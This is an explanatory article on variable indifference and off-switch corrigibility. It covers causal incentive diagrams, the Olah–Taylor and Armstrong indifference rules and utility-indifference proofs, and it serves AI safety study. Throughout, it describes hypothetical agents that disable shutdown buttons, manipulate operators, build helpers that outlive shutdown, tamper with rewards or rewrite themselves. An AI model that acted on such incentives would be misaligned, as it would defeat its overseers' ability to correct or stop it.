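# Variable indifference: building agents that do not try to influence chosen variables

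## What it means for an agent to be indifferent to a variable

An artificial agent has variable indifference if it pursues a goal but has no reason to influence certain variables chosen by its designers, called the protected variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the position of a vase, a user's political opinions, or the program that computes the agent's score. An indifferent agent may still affect a protected variable while pursuing its goal, but it gains nothing by doing so.

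The question arises mostly in reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. If changing a person's habits or tampering with the reward function earns more reward, the search will favour behaviour that does so. Designers can try to prevent such changes, for example by keeping the reward function on a machine the agent cannot reach, or they can try to remove the agent's incentive to make them. Variable indifference takes the second approach.

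### The passage in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Two of the five problems start from a badly chosen objective. One is side effects. For example, a robot that cleans an office might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The other is reward hacking, where the agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might switch off its vision.

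Amodei and colleagues list variable indifference ninth among ten preliminary ideas against reward hacking, and describe it in five sentences, with no algorithm or experiment. They write that we often want an agent to optimise some variables without trying to optimise others. For example, we might want an agent to maximise reward without optimising what the reward function is, or without trying to manipulate human behaviour. They have in mind some way to steer "optimization pressure", the tendency of a good search to exploit anything that raises the score, around the protected parts of the world.

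The choice of examples makes sense because Amodei and colleagues have just pointed out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute any reward. An agent with a wide enough reach could therefore tamper with it. A person who helps determine the reward is also part of this apparatus, so the agent may have an incentive to coerce them.

Other methods on the same list restrict the agent or its reward function. A sandbox prevents tampering by isolating the agent from its reward signal. Training the reward function in advance and then freezing it also prevents tampering, but the function can't learn anything afterwards. "Adversarial blinding" keeps the agent from understanding some part of its environment, such as how its reward is produced. Variable indifference needs none of these restrictions, because the agent could know all about the protected variable and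 be able to change it, yet still not try to influence it. A good part of the appeal is that a reward function could then keep learning from people while the agent is at work.

According to the paper, a true solution would have applications throughout safety. It suggests connections to avoiding side effects and to counterfactual reasoning, but develops neither. Counterfactual reasoning is relevant because finding out whether an agent benefits from influencing a variable requires comparing what happens with what would have happened without that influence. The paper also warns that the variables designers protect must be the ones they care about in the world, "as opposed to aliased or partially observed versions of them". An aliased variable is a measured or modelled stand-in that designers mistake for the real thing.

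A few pages earlier, though, in the section on side effects, Amodei and colleagues use "indifference" to describe a danger rather than a remedy. They say that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference over everything else. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the vase counts for nothing and even a tiny advantage is enough reason to break it.

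The two passages don't contradict each other, because they concern different variables and use "indifferent" in different senses. Designers would like the robot to look after the vase, but they fear an agent that tries to influence its own reward function or people's opinions. In the vase example, "indifferent" means that the objective leaves the vase out, while in the passage on reward hacking it means that the agent has no reason to influence the variable.

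### Three attitudes to a variable

Someone who calls an agent indifferent to a variable, or careful with it, may have any of these in mind:

- The variable does not appear in the objective.
- The agent has no reason to influence the variable.
- The agent works to keep the variable as it is.

An agent is indifferent to a variable when it has no reason to influence it, and leaving the variable out of the objective is not enough to ensure this. Consider again the cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes as far as it can tell. Its objective doesn't mention the people in the office or give what they report any value in itself, positive or negative. Yet one of the tricks that Amodei and colleagues list is that the robot hides whenever people are around, so that they can't tell it about new types of messes. Cutting off these reports is useful to the robot because it gets more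 reward when it knows of fewer messes.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the general point in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that choosing a reward function that does not depend on the variable is not enough, because instrumental incentives (incentives to use something as a means) emerge when the variable interacts with the rest of the environment. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026), a paper on the formal theory of value, includes the same caveat. In its procedure for drawing decision problems as graphs, variables that contribute no value of their own get no value node, but they may still matter instrumentally through their effects.

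Now suppose the robot has no reason to influence the reports, so it gains nothing by hiding. It may still go behind a cupboard to clean up dust and miss someone's complaint about a coffee stain. The robot has then affected the variable, but that was not why it went there.

A robot that worked to keep the reports as they are would have a reason to interfere if the office manager asked staff to report less. Amodei and colleagues identified this problem in the crudest penalty for side effects, which grows with the distance between the present state of the world and the initial state. An agent under this penalty resists every source of change, including natural processes and other agents. Impact measures, which compare the world with a baseline such as the agent doing nothing, are meant to avoid this, but they still give the agent a reason to manage the size of its effect. Farquhar and colleagues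 therefore distinguish between not intending to affect a state, trying not to influence it, and trying to hold it constant.

They also give a reason for wanting the agent to have no intent to influence users' preferences. An incentive to encourage the "right" preferences would require somebody to specify which preferences are right, a task they call unenviable. An incentive to preserve users' current preferences is hardly better, since it would give the agent a reason to oppose anyone who might change a user's mind. If the agent is indifferent to how preferences change, nobody has to specify which ones it should encourage or preserve.

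### Policies, interventions and counterfactuals

Saying exactly when an agent has "no reason" to influence something requires a few definitions. An agent is a system that selects actions to score well on an objective, and its utility is that score. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for everything the agent might observe when it has to choose. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility. Incentives are then properties of the optimal policies in a given environment. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) stress that this requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside, only the assumption that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal.

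An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, sets a variable $X$ to a value $x$ from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the consequences follow. This differs from observing that $X$ has the value $x$. Seeing a wet lawn is evidence of rain, but wetting the lawn with a hose does not make it rain. The counterfactual $Y_x$ is the value that $Y$ would have had under the intervention, with all the background chance factors unchanged.

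A causal influence diagram combines these pieces in a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to direct effects, without cycles. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest describe the environment. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe the variable it comes from before choosing. These diagrams are still in use; *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise its problem.

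*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) contains a three-node example. A recommender system decides whether to show a user political or apolitical posts ($D$). The posts affect the user's opinions ($O$), and posts and opinions together affect the number of clicks ($U$), which is the utility. The arrows are $D \to O$, $O \to U$ and $D \to U$. The designers want clicks but do not want the system to get them by manipulating opinions, so $O$ is the protected variable.

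### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its utility by way of that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* has the definition under the shorter name "control incentive", and *Agent Incentives* (2021) has the longer one. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some observations $\mathbf{pa}_D$ that occur with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ such that

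$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D].$$

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility under its optimal policy. The left-hand side contains a nested counterfactual. $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have taken had the agent chosen $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when $X$ takes that value while the agent's actual decision and everything that affects utility by other routes stay the same. If the two sides differ, the agent's choice affects its expected utility partly through $X$.

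Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Say that political posts harden the user's opinions and apolitical posts leave them moderate, and that clicks per day are as follows:

| | Moderate opinions | Hardened opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 6 | 5 |
| Political posts | 4 | 10 |

Apolitical posts lead to moderate opinions and 6 clicks. Political posts lead to hardened opinions and 10 clicks, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. We can test for an instrumental control incentive on opinions by keeping the political posts but giving the user the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Clicks drop from 10 to 4, so the incentive is present. In this case, political posts are optimal only because they change the user's opinions. If opinions were held at moderate, apolitical posts would get more clicks, 6 against 4.

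Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, picture the same test another way. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable and one that affects it through every other route. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the agent has an incentive to influence the variable.

Often nobody knows the numbers, but the graph alone may be enough to answer the question. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision $D$ to the utility $U$ that passes through $X$. This path is written $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$, where each dashed arrow may stand for several steps. In the recommender example, the path goes from posts to opinions to clicks.

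An instrumental control incentive requires both halves of the path. Carey's fuller version of the diagram includes the opinions the user held before seeing any posts. Those opinions affect clicks, and the system would benefit from setting them if it could, but no arrow leads to them from the decision, so they carry no instrumental control incentive. The older concept of value of control does not exclude such cases. Carey, Langlois and colleagues object that, by that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no way to do so.

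If we delete the arrow from opinions to clicks, so that political posts bring 10 clicks and apolitical posts 6 whatever the user thinks, no path to clicks runs through opinions and the incentive to influence them is gone. The system still shows political posts, and the user's opinions still harden. The system is indifferent to opinions in the strict sense, but the user is no better off. Carey introduces a separate term, impact incentive, for an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence is a means or only a side effect.

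Deleting the arrow from posts to opinions instead would be prevention, because the system could no longer affect opinions. Designers can rarely delete either arrow from the world, but they can change the objective. Farquhar and colleagues train the agent on a utility computed as though its action had no effect on the protected variable, even though the real effect remains.

The graphical test can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. Without a path, no set of numbers that fits the graph can produce the incentive, while a path shows only that some set would. For example, if posts only shift opinions between moderate and slightly less moderate, and clicks depend only on whether opinions are extreme, there is a path but no incentive to influence opinions. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, a limit that Everitt and colleagues concede applies to graphical analysis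 generally. It gives the same answer whether influencing a variable would gain the agent one click a year or thousands.

The definition also covers only a single decision, while a recommender makes many. One can hold the later decisions fixed or treat a whole policy as one decision, but Everitt and colleagues find drawbacks in both. Even the negative answer can mislead when several parts of a system adapt to each other. Their example is a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions to get high scores from a critic, and the critic learns to predict the actual reward. In the diagram, the actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path to it runs through the state of the environment. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic scores actions by the reward they lead to.

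The answer depends on which variables the designers put in the graph. Suppose they cannot observe a user's opinions and have only the score from a questionnaire. The score depends on the opinions and has no effect on clicks, so the test finds no incentive on the score. The designers may then conclude that the agent has no incentive to influence the opinions, even though the path to clicks through the opinions remains. This is the graphical version of the mistake that Amodei and colleagues warned of when they wrote about aliased variables.

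## Ignoring one channel: the rule of Olah and Taylor

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers no algorithm for variable indifference, but one of its authors, Chris Olah, had already thought of one. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, helped him formalise it and published the result earlier in 2016 as *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The agent chooses its action $A$ to maximise some quantity $C$, but ignores any effect the action has on $C$ through another variable $B$, the channel. For example, $C$ might be the agent's reward signal and $B$ the source code of the program that computes it.

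### Two draws from the agent's behaviour

An agent that ignores its effect on the channel still needs to predict the channel's value. If $B$ is whether anyone presses a shutdown button, for instance, the agent can't plan without a probability that someone will press it. Olah and Taylor's rule calculates this probability from the agent's own behaviour but doesn't count a change in it as a gain.

Let $d$ be a probability distribution over actions, describing how the agent behaves, and let $d'$ be any alternative. Taylor defines

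$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim d,\; A'\sim d',\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),\,do(B))}\,[U(C)].$$

There are two draws here. We first draw an action $A$ from $d$ and see what value of $B$ it leads to. We then draw a second action $A'$ from $d'$, set $B$ from outside to the value we just got, and see what $C$ and its utility $U(C)$ turn out to be. The distribution $d$ is optimal if

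$$d \in \arg\max_{d'} v_d(d'),$$

which means that no other way of behaving does better when $B$ keeps the distribution that $d$ produces. Everitt, Fox and colleagues' picture of an agent with two copies of its decision has the same structure. $A$ acts only through the channel, $A'$ acts through everything else, and the agent can only improve $A'$.

Because $d$ appears on both sides, we can't score each action separately and take the best. The scores depend on $B$, and $B$ depends on what the agent does. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some $d$ always passes the test. For each $d$, consider the set of its best replies, the distributions $d'$ that maximise $v_d(d')$. The theorem guarantees that some $d$ belongs to its own set of best replies if a few conditions hold, and they do here. The distributions over a finite list of actions form a closed, bounded and convex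 space. Each set of best replies is non-empty, and it is convex because any mixture of actions that tie for best is also best. The map from distributions to best replies has a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of distributions approaches a limit and their best replies approach a limit too, the second limit is a best reply to the first.

Kakutani's theorem is also a standard way to prove that games have Nash equilibria, and Taylor points out that a program for finding Nash equilibria could find $d$. In practice the computation will usually be hard, but the definition extends naturally to approximately optimal behaviour.

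### The paperclip game

The theorem guarantees a distribution over actions, which may include more than one action. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a small game in which no single action satisfies the rule. An agent that makes paperclips has a shutdown button. Its utility is the number of paperclips it makes if nobody presses the button, but if somebody does, it gets utility for having shut down instead. The agent has four actions, and making 10 paperclips causes the humans to press the button.

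| Action | Utility with button pressed | Utility with button not pressed | What really happens | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 10 | 0 | Not pressed | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5 | 0 | Pressed | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | 0 | 10 | Pressed | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 0 | 9 | Not pressed | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the figures in the last column and destroys the button, for a utility of 9.

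Under Olah and Taylor's rule, the agent treats the probability of a press, $p$, as given. Shutting down is then worth $10p$, pressing the button $5p$, making 10 paperclips $10(1-p)$, and destroying the button $9(1-p)$. The agent gets no credit for causing or preventing a press, so it has no reason to press the button instead of shutting down, or to give up a paperclip to destroy the button.

But it can't settle on either of the other two actions. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, so $p=0$ and it would do better to make paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the humans always press the button, so $p=1$ and it would do better to shut down. So it must mix the two actions in proportions that make them worth the same, which means $10p = 10(1-p)$, or $p=1/2$. Since the humans press the button exactly when the agent makes paperclips, the agent must do each half the time.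 Both actions are then worth 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

This agent's real utility is always 0. Half the time it shuts down although nobody has pressed the button, and half the time it makes paperclips and the humans press it. The formula gives a value of 5 because it includes combinations that never occur. In the formula, the agent shuts down with the button pressed a quarter of the time, and makes 10 paperclips with the button not pressed another quarter of the time. Each of these is worth 10, so the average is 5.

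A reader of the post found a simpler case. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and then chooses 0 or 1, and the agent scores a point if the two differ. The opponent always copies the agent, so the real score is 0. If $B$ is the opponent's choice, an agent following the rule picks at random and expects to score half a point, because it treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own.

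### When the agent can see the button

The result might be due to the game, because the agent has to commit before it knows whether anyone will press the button. Taylor also considered a ten-step game in which the agent can see the button. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for good. The humans press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless it has destroyed the button by then. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and otherwise the number of steps it spends shut down.

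Taylor suggested that the agent could make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shut down. The humans would press the button half the time, and the policy would be worth 5. However, the discussion of the post produced a better policy for those odds, in which the agent makes eight paperclips, looks at the button, and shuts down if it is pressed or makes two more if it isn't. This is worth 2 if the button is pressed and 10 if it isn't, an average of 6.

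The corrected solution is again a mixture of two extremes. With probability 4/9 the agent shuts down at the start, and with probability 5/9 it makes paperclips until it sees the humans press the button. Each option is worth 50/9, or about 5.6, by the agent's calculation. The real average is 10/9, or about 1.1, because an agent that keeps working always gets stopped after eight paperclips and is off for only two steps. Seeing the button helps, since the agent now stops when the humans press it. But it still shuts down needlessly almost half the time, because it needs to make its own estimate of $p$ come true.

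### Armstrong's fixed distribution

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed a method called utility indifference for off switches in 2010, suggested dropping this requirement. In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016), he gives $B$ a distribution that doesn't depend on the action at all. An ordinary maximiser with background evidence $e$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{b,c} U(c)\,P(c\mid b,a,e)\,P(b\mid a,e).$$

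Armstrong replaces $P(b\mid a,e)$ with $P(b\mid e)$, which amounts to cutting the arrow from the action to $B$. Because $B$ actually depends on the action, computing $P(b\mid e)$ requires assuming a distribution over the agent's actions. Armstrong's version therefore has two distributions over actions, as Olah and Taylor's does, but the agent optimises only one of them. Olah and Taylor require the two to be the same.

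The advantage is that the agent now has an ordinary maximisation to solve, so it doesn't need to randomise. In the paperclip game, suppose the designers fix the probability of a press at 10%. Making 10 paperclips is then worth 9, against 8.1 for destroying the button, 1 for shutting down and 0.5 for pressing the button. The agent makes its paperclips and leaves the button alone. But the humans then press the button every time, rather than 10% of the time. If the designers fixed the probability at 90%, the agent would shut down immediately and nobody would ever press the button.

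Armstrong suspected that his version might behave oddly because the assumed distribution isn't a natural one, and the first objection in the comments is about this. If the agent assumes that it acts at random, and random actions would never lead the humans to press the button, it will be confident that nobody will press it. It then has no reason to use resources to check, even if its actual actions make a press very likely.

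A reply in the comments proposes updating the distribution at each step. The agent takes full account of its past actions and observations, and assumes a random choice only for the action it is now considering. Once it has done something that might lead to a press, it will look at the button. This removes the worst of the mismatch, but another comment points out that the agent also needs an assumption about its actions in the rest of the game, and suggests combining the update with Olah and Taylor's fixed point.

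Updating creates a different problem, because the agent may want to rewrite itself. Suppose it now puts the probability of a press at 10% and knows that later evidence could move this to 60%, which would lead it to prepare for shutdown. It currently treats the button as an independent event with a 10% chance whatever evidence comes in, so it calculates that those preparations would be a waste. It would therefore prefer to become an agent that sticks to 10%. This means the rule is not reflectively stable: an agent following it would choose another rule if it could. None of the replies solves this. One commenter suggests taking the distribution from a separate predictor that forecasts the agent's behaviour well, perhaps a more capable AI that only answers questions, but doesn't work the idea out.

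### The lottery objection

A comment written three years later describes how the agent could exploit the button under Armstrong's formula. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for somebody to press the button if the ticket loses, so if nobody presses it, the ticket must have won. Since $P(b\mid e)$ is fixed, the agent still gives some weight to the case in which nobody presses the button, and in that case it expects to win.

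For example, suppose the ticket has a one in a million chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 paperclips, and the agent gives equal weight to a press and no press. The plan seems to be worth about 500 paperclips, because the agent treats the prize as certain in half of the cases it considers, but the ticket is actually worth a thousandth of a paperclip. According to the comment, the outcome looks excellent whether or not anyone presses the button. That seems too strong, because a pressed button is now a sign that the ticket lost. But one good case is enough to make the plan attractive, so the agent has a strong incentive to control what makes the button go down, which is what the designers wanted to avoid.

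This objection doesn't apply to Olah and Taylor's formula, which uses $do(B)$ where Armstrong's formula conditions on $b$. An intervention that keeps the button up has no effect on the lottery. The ticket still has a one in a million chance of winning, so the agent gains nothing by making the button depend on it. Armstrong's formula can be repaired by keeping its fixed weights but setting $B$ through an intervention.

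### Cutting the button off from its causes

The intervention has its own drawback, because it also cuts the button off from everything that would normally lead someone to press it. In another example from the discussion of Olah and Taylor's post, somebody flips a fair coin, the agent sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips are valuable only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't. Suppose a paperclip is worth 6 when the button is pressed and a staple is worth 4 when it isn't. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would earn 5 on average. Under the rule, the agent always makes a paperclip and earns 3 on average, because it treats the button as equally likely to be pressed or not, even after seeing the coin.

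This result can be defended, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers asked the agent to ignore that channel. But the agent in this game can't influence the coin or the button, so paying attention to the coin would have been harmless. A well-built agent might notice that its operators are getting ready to shut it down, conclude that something is wrong with its goal, and begin a safe shutdown before it does more damage. The rule doesn't produce this behaviour. According to the discussion, Taylor knew of a version that does, but an agent following it would want to rewrite itself, as would one built on the updating version of Armstrong's proposal.

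Taylor examined the difficulty further in a second post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), which replaces the imagined intervention with a rare real event. With a tiny probability $\epsilon$, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability another mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent gets utility only when one of the mechanisms is active. It gets $U_a$, for its normal task, if the first mechanism is active, and $U_b$, for shutting down, if the second is. The designers weight the two cases by $q$ and $1-q$. If the weights match the real chances that the button stays up or goes down, the result is the causal form of Olah and Taylor's rule.

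This agent has no reason to press the button or to guard it, because in the cases it cares about, no amount of force changes whether the button goes down. Before the button can go down, the agent gathers resources and puts off important decisions, since it will soon learn which utility function applies. The designers would want this behavior, but two things go wrong.

First, the agent makes bad bets. Suppose an operator wants to press the button half the time and almost always succeeds. Someone offers a bet in which the agent gains 10 paperclips if the operator wants to press the button but it stays up, and loses 1 paperclip otherwise. If the hidden mechanism held the button up, the agent would win half the time and gain 4.5 paperclips on average, so it accepts, although in practice it almost always loses.

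The other problem is more dangerous. If the button doesn't go down when the operators press it, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. A failed button is one of the two cases the agent cares about, so despite its indifference to the button, the agent has an incentive to make sure in advance that nobody uses bombs, for instance by psychologically manipulating the operators. The designers could tell the operators not to use other means if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic.

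Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring nearly everything that is likely to happen. Taylor would prefer a method without causal counterfactuals but is unsure whether one exists. A later result suggests that at least the betting problem is not specific to this construction. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (2023) proves that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak condition of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition on making sensible bets. The conflict arises even though the betting condition applies only to choices between actions that give the event the same probability.

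### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call the idea "causal indifference" and trace it to Taylor's second post. They write $H=0$ for a request to shut down and $H=1$ for no request, with a reward $R^N$ for the agent's normal task and a reward $R^S$ for shutting down. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N\mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S\mid do(H=0)].$$

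They classify this as a path-specific objective that leaves out the effect of the agent's earlier decision on the request. The weights on the two cases are fixed, so the formula is closer to Armstrong's version than to the fixed point, but the interventions protect it against the lottery. It also avoids the pointless shutdowns. In the ten-step game, with equal weights on a press and no press, the agent chooses the policy worth 6, working until the humans press the button and then stopping.

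Carey and Everitt find that a causally indifferent agent prepares for a shutdown request without trying to cause or prevent it. For example, it won't build helper agents that would keep running after it shuts down, because they would count against it if the request came. They prove that the agent obeys shutdown requests and that its user can stay in control, but the proof needs two assumptions. The first is that some obedient policy exists. The second is that indifference is enough to keep the human vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever it would be better than letting the agent continue, and that shutting the agent down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome would.

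The assumption about vigilance can fail, because the agent has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an agent can manipulate its operator, who is equally likely to want it shut down or not. Manipulation earns the agent extra reward whatever the operator then asks for, so the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever request it gets. But manipulation may also stop the operator from requesting a shutdown they want. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

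## Indifference to an off switch

A shutdown button works only if the agent lets people press it. An agent can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, so an ordinary utility maximiser has an incentive to disable the button or influence the people who control it. Olah and Taylor's rule, with the button press as the protected variable, makes the agent ignore its own influence on whether a human presses the button. An older idea is to compensate the agent for whatever it loses when somebody presses it.

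Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would probably leave them alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. To set the two utilities equal by hand, the designers would need to know how much utility the AI gets from defection, and if they knew that, they could make defection worthless instead. Armstrong's method requires them to be able to read and change the utility function, but not to understand it.

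### The compensating term

Let $u$ be the agent's utility function and $X$ an event with two outcomes, where $X=1$ sets off the explosives and $X=0$ doesn't. Sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to $X$. Within a group $E$, let $E_1$ be the worlds where $X=1$ and $E_0$ the worlds where $X=0$, and let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be the expected utility in each. The new utility function $v$ is the same as $u$ except in the worlds where $X=1$, where

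$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The average of $v$ over $E_1$ is $U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0)$. The agent therefore expects the same utility whatever the value of $X$, and Armstrong proves that its decisions before $X$ don't depend on the probability that $X=1$. The correction adds the same amount to every world in $E_1$, so the agent's ranking of those worlds doesn't change.

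Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for $X$, partly because the probability of each outcome stays constant. If the agent worked out that one of the outcomes was impossible, it would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction.

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button that people press in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on agents that accept correction. The notation is the one that Carey and Everitt use for causal indifference, with $R^N$ for the normal task, $R^S$ for shutting down and $H=0$ for a shutdown request. The agent follows a policy $\pi_1$ before it learns $H$ and a policy $\pi_2$ afterwards. The compensation is

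$$f(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0],$$

and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[H R^N + (1-H)(R^S + f(\pi_1))].$$

(Carey and Everitt's listing has $R^N$ in place of $R^S$ in the last expression, apparently a misprint, since $f$ measures the gap between the two.) If a request has probability $p$, the expected utility is $(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]$ from the normal case plus $p$ times the compensated value of shutdown. That compensated value is also $\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]$, so the total does not depend on $p$. Before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent maximises its normal utility on the assumption that nobody will.

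### What the compensation leaves out

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, so the compensation is 9. Disabling the button subtracts 1 from the agent's total and leaves only a tiny chance that the button will work. Without compensation, an agent that expects a press half the time averages 5.5 if it leaves the button alone and about 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. With compensation, it gets 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it. The table adds other things the agent might do beforehand, again with invented numbers.

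| Action beforehand | Normal operation | Shutdown | Compensation | Agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Maintain the button | 9.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Prepare for shutdown | 9.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Build a helper that ignores the button | 10.5 | −100 | 110.5 | 10.5 |
| Build a helper that obeys the button | 10.4 | 1 | 9.4 | 10.4 |

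The last column always matches the column for normal operation because the compensation makes up the difference. Maintaining the button lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, but the agent gains nothing from doing so and lets the button rust. Carey and Everitt, following Soares and colleagues, say this failure is limited to equipment that the agent uses only for shutdown. If the button's wire also carried the agent's work orders, the agent would maintain the wire.

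Preparing for shutdown, for instance by bringing a machine to a safe stop, would raise the value of shutdown from 1 to 5, before subtracting the 0.1 lost by preparing. An uncompensated agent that expected a press half the time and couldn't touch the button would accept that loss. The compensated agent wouldn't, because its compensation would fall by as much as the value of shutdown rose.

The most worrying case is a helper that keeps running after the agent has shut down. Such a helper might do great damage, so the designers tried to discourage the agent from building one by making that outcome worth −100. But the compensation rises to 110.5 and cancels the penalty. The agent builds the helper that ignores the button because leaving out the code for obeying it saves 0.1.

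The lottery objection to Armstrong's later proposal applies here too, because the formula conditions on there being no request instead of imposing that from outside. If the ticket loses and somebody presses the button, the agent is compensated as though the ticket had won. A quantum measurement would avoid this because the agent can't make the outcome depend on a lottery, but it may be able to do so with a human's decision to press a button.

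### What Carey and Everitt prove

Carey and Everitt examine utility indifference with the same tools they use for causal indifference. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if the agent obeys, the human stays vigilant, and shutdown does no harm on average. These are the same three elements as in their result on causal indifference. The agent must also obey requests that somebody imposes from outside, as in $do(H=0)$.

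Utility indifference achieves only a weak form of this, in which the agent obeys every request that can arise under its policy. If an operator never asks for shutdown at night, an agent that would ignore a request at night could still be weakly shutdown instructable, which would matter if the operator's habits changed. Carey and Everitt show that full obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a test of human control that the weak form can fail: if the human's values and behaviour changed in any way that didn't undermine vigilance, the human would still do at least as well as if the agent had shut down.

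Even the weak result needs four conditions, along with a large enough penalty for staying on after a request. Every request must have some chance of occurring, and shutdown must be harmless under every policy. The other two conditions are harder to meet, because the human must remain vigilant and the agent must remain able to obey whatever the agent does to maximise its normal utility on the assumption that no request will come. The helper in the table breaks the last condition, because the agent can't shut everything down once the helper exists. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists, since an agent that takes shutdown into account will avoid actions that make obedience impossible. Both methods fail in the case of the manipulated operator from the previous section.

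### Three goals for indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sort the methods by what designers want from them. Their example is a robot at a concert that first hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink and then serves drinks at the bar. Half the people who arrive are old enough, and the robot can guess correctly from their looks two times out of three. It loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human check finds a mistake. These checks happen 1% of the time. At the bar, it earns a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

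A robot earns about 0.50 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. The designers want its behaviour at the bar to depend on the wristbands, but they don't want this to give it a reason to hand out more.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the first goal *event-dependent rewards*, where the reward depends on an event but the agent has no reason to change the event's probability. Adding up a separate reward for each outcome is enough if the event is "unriggable", meaning that no policy can change its expected probability. Wristbands are riggable, so the designers need a substitute. One option is to base the reward on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of always asking for identification. This requires a sensible default policy and a model of the world good enough to work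 out what that policy would lead to. The reward also no longer depends on the actual wristband, so people can't use the real event to control the agent, and a button with this kind of reward would be useless.

Another substitute still makes the reward depend on the real event. The robot's drink reward counts only in the rare cases where a human checks identification, and whether it is positive or negative depends on what the check shows. The robot can't influence who gets a check or how old they are, and it can't tell in advance which cases will count. Taylor's construction with two hidden mechanisms works similarly. The designers have to find auxiliary events that the agent can't rig, that are never more probable than the real outcomes they stand for, and that are never ruled out while the agent still has choices to make.

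The second goal is *effective disbelief*, where the agent acts as though some event will never happen. This requires an unriggable event $Z$ and a constant reward $c$ whenever $Z$ occurs:

$$R' = I_Z\,c + (1-I_Z)R,$$

where $I_Z$ is 1 if $Z$ occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing the agent does can affect its reward when $Z$ occurs, so it plans only for the other case. An agent with a constant reward if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain of tails. The wristband robot can disbelieve in the absence of human checks, and it then sorts people honestly because it acts as if a human will check everyone.

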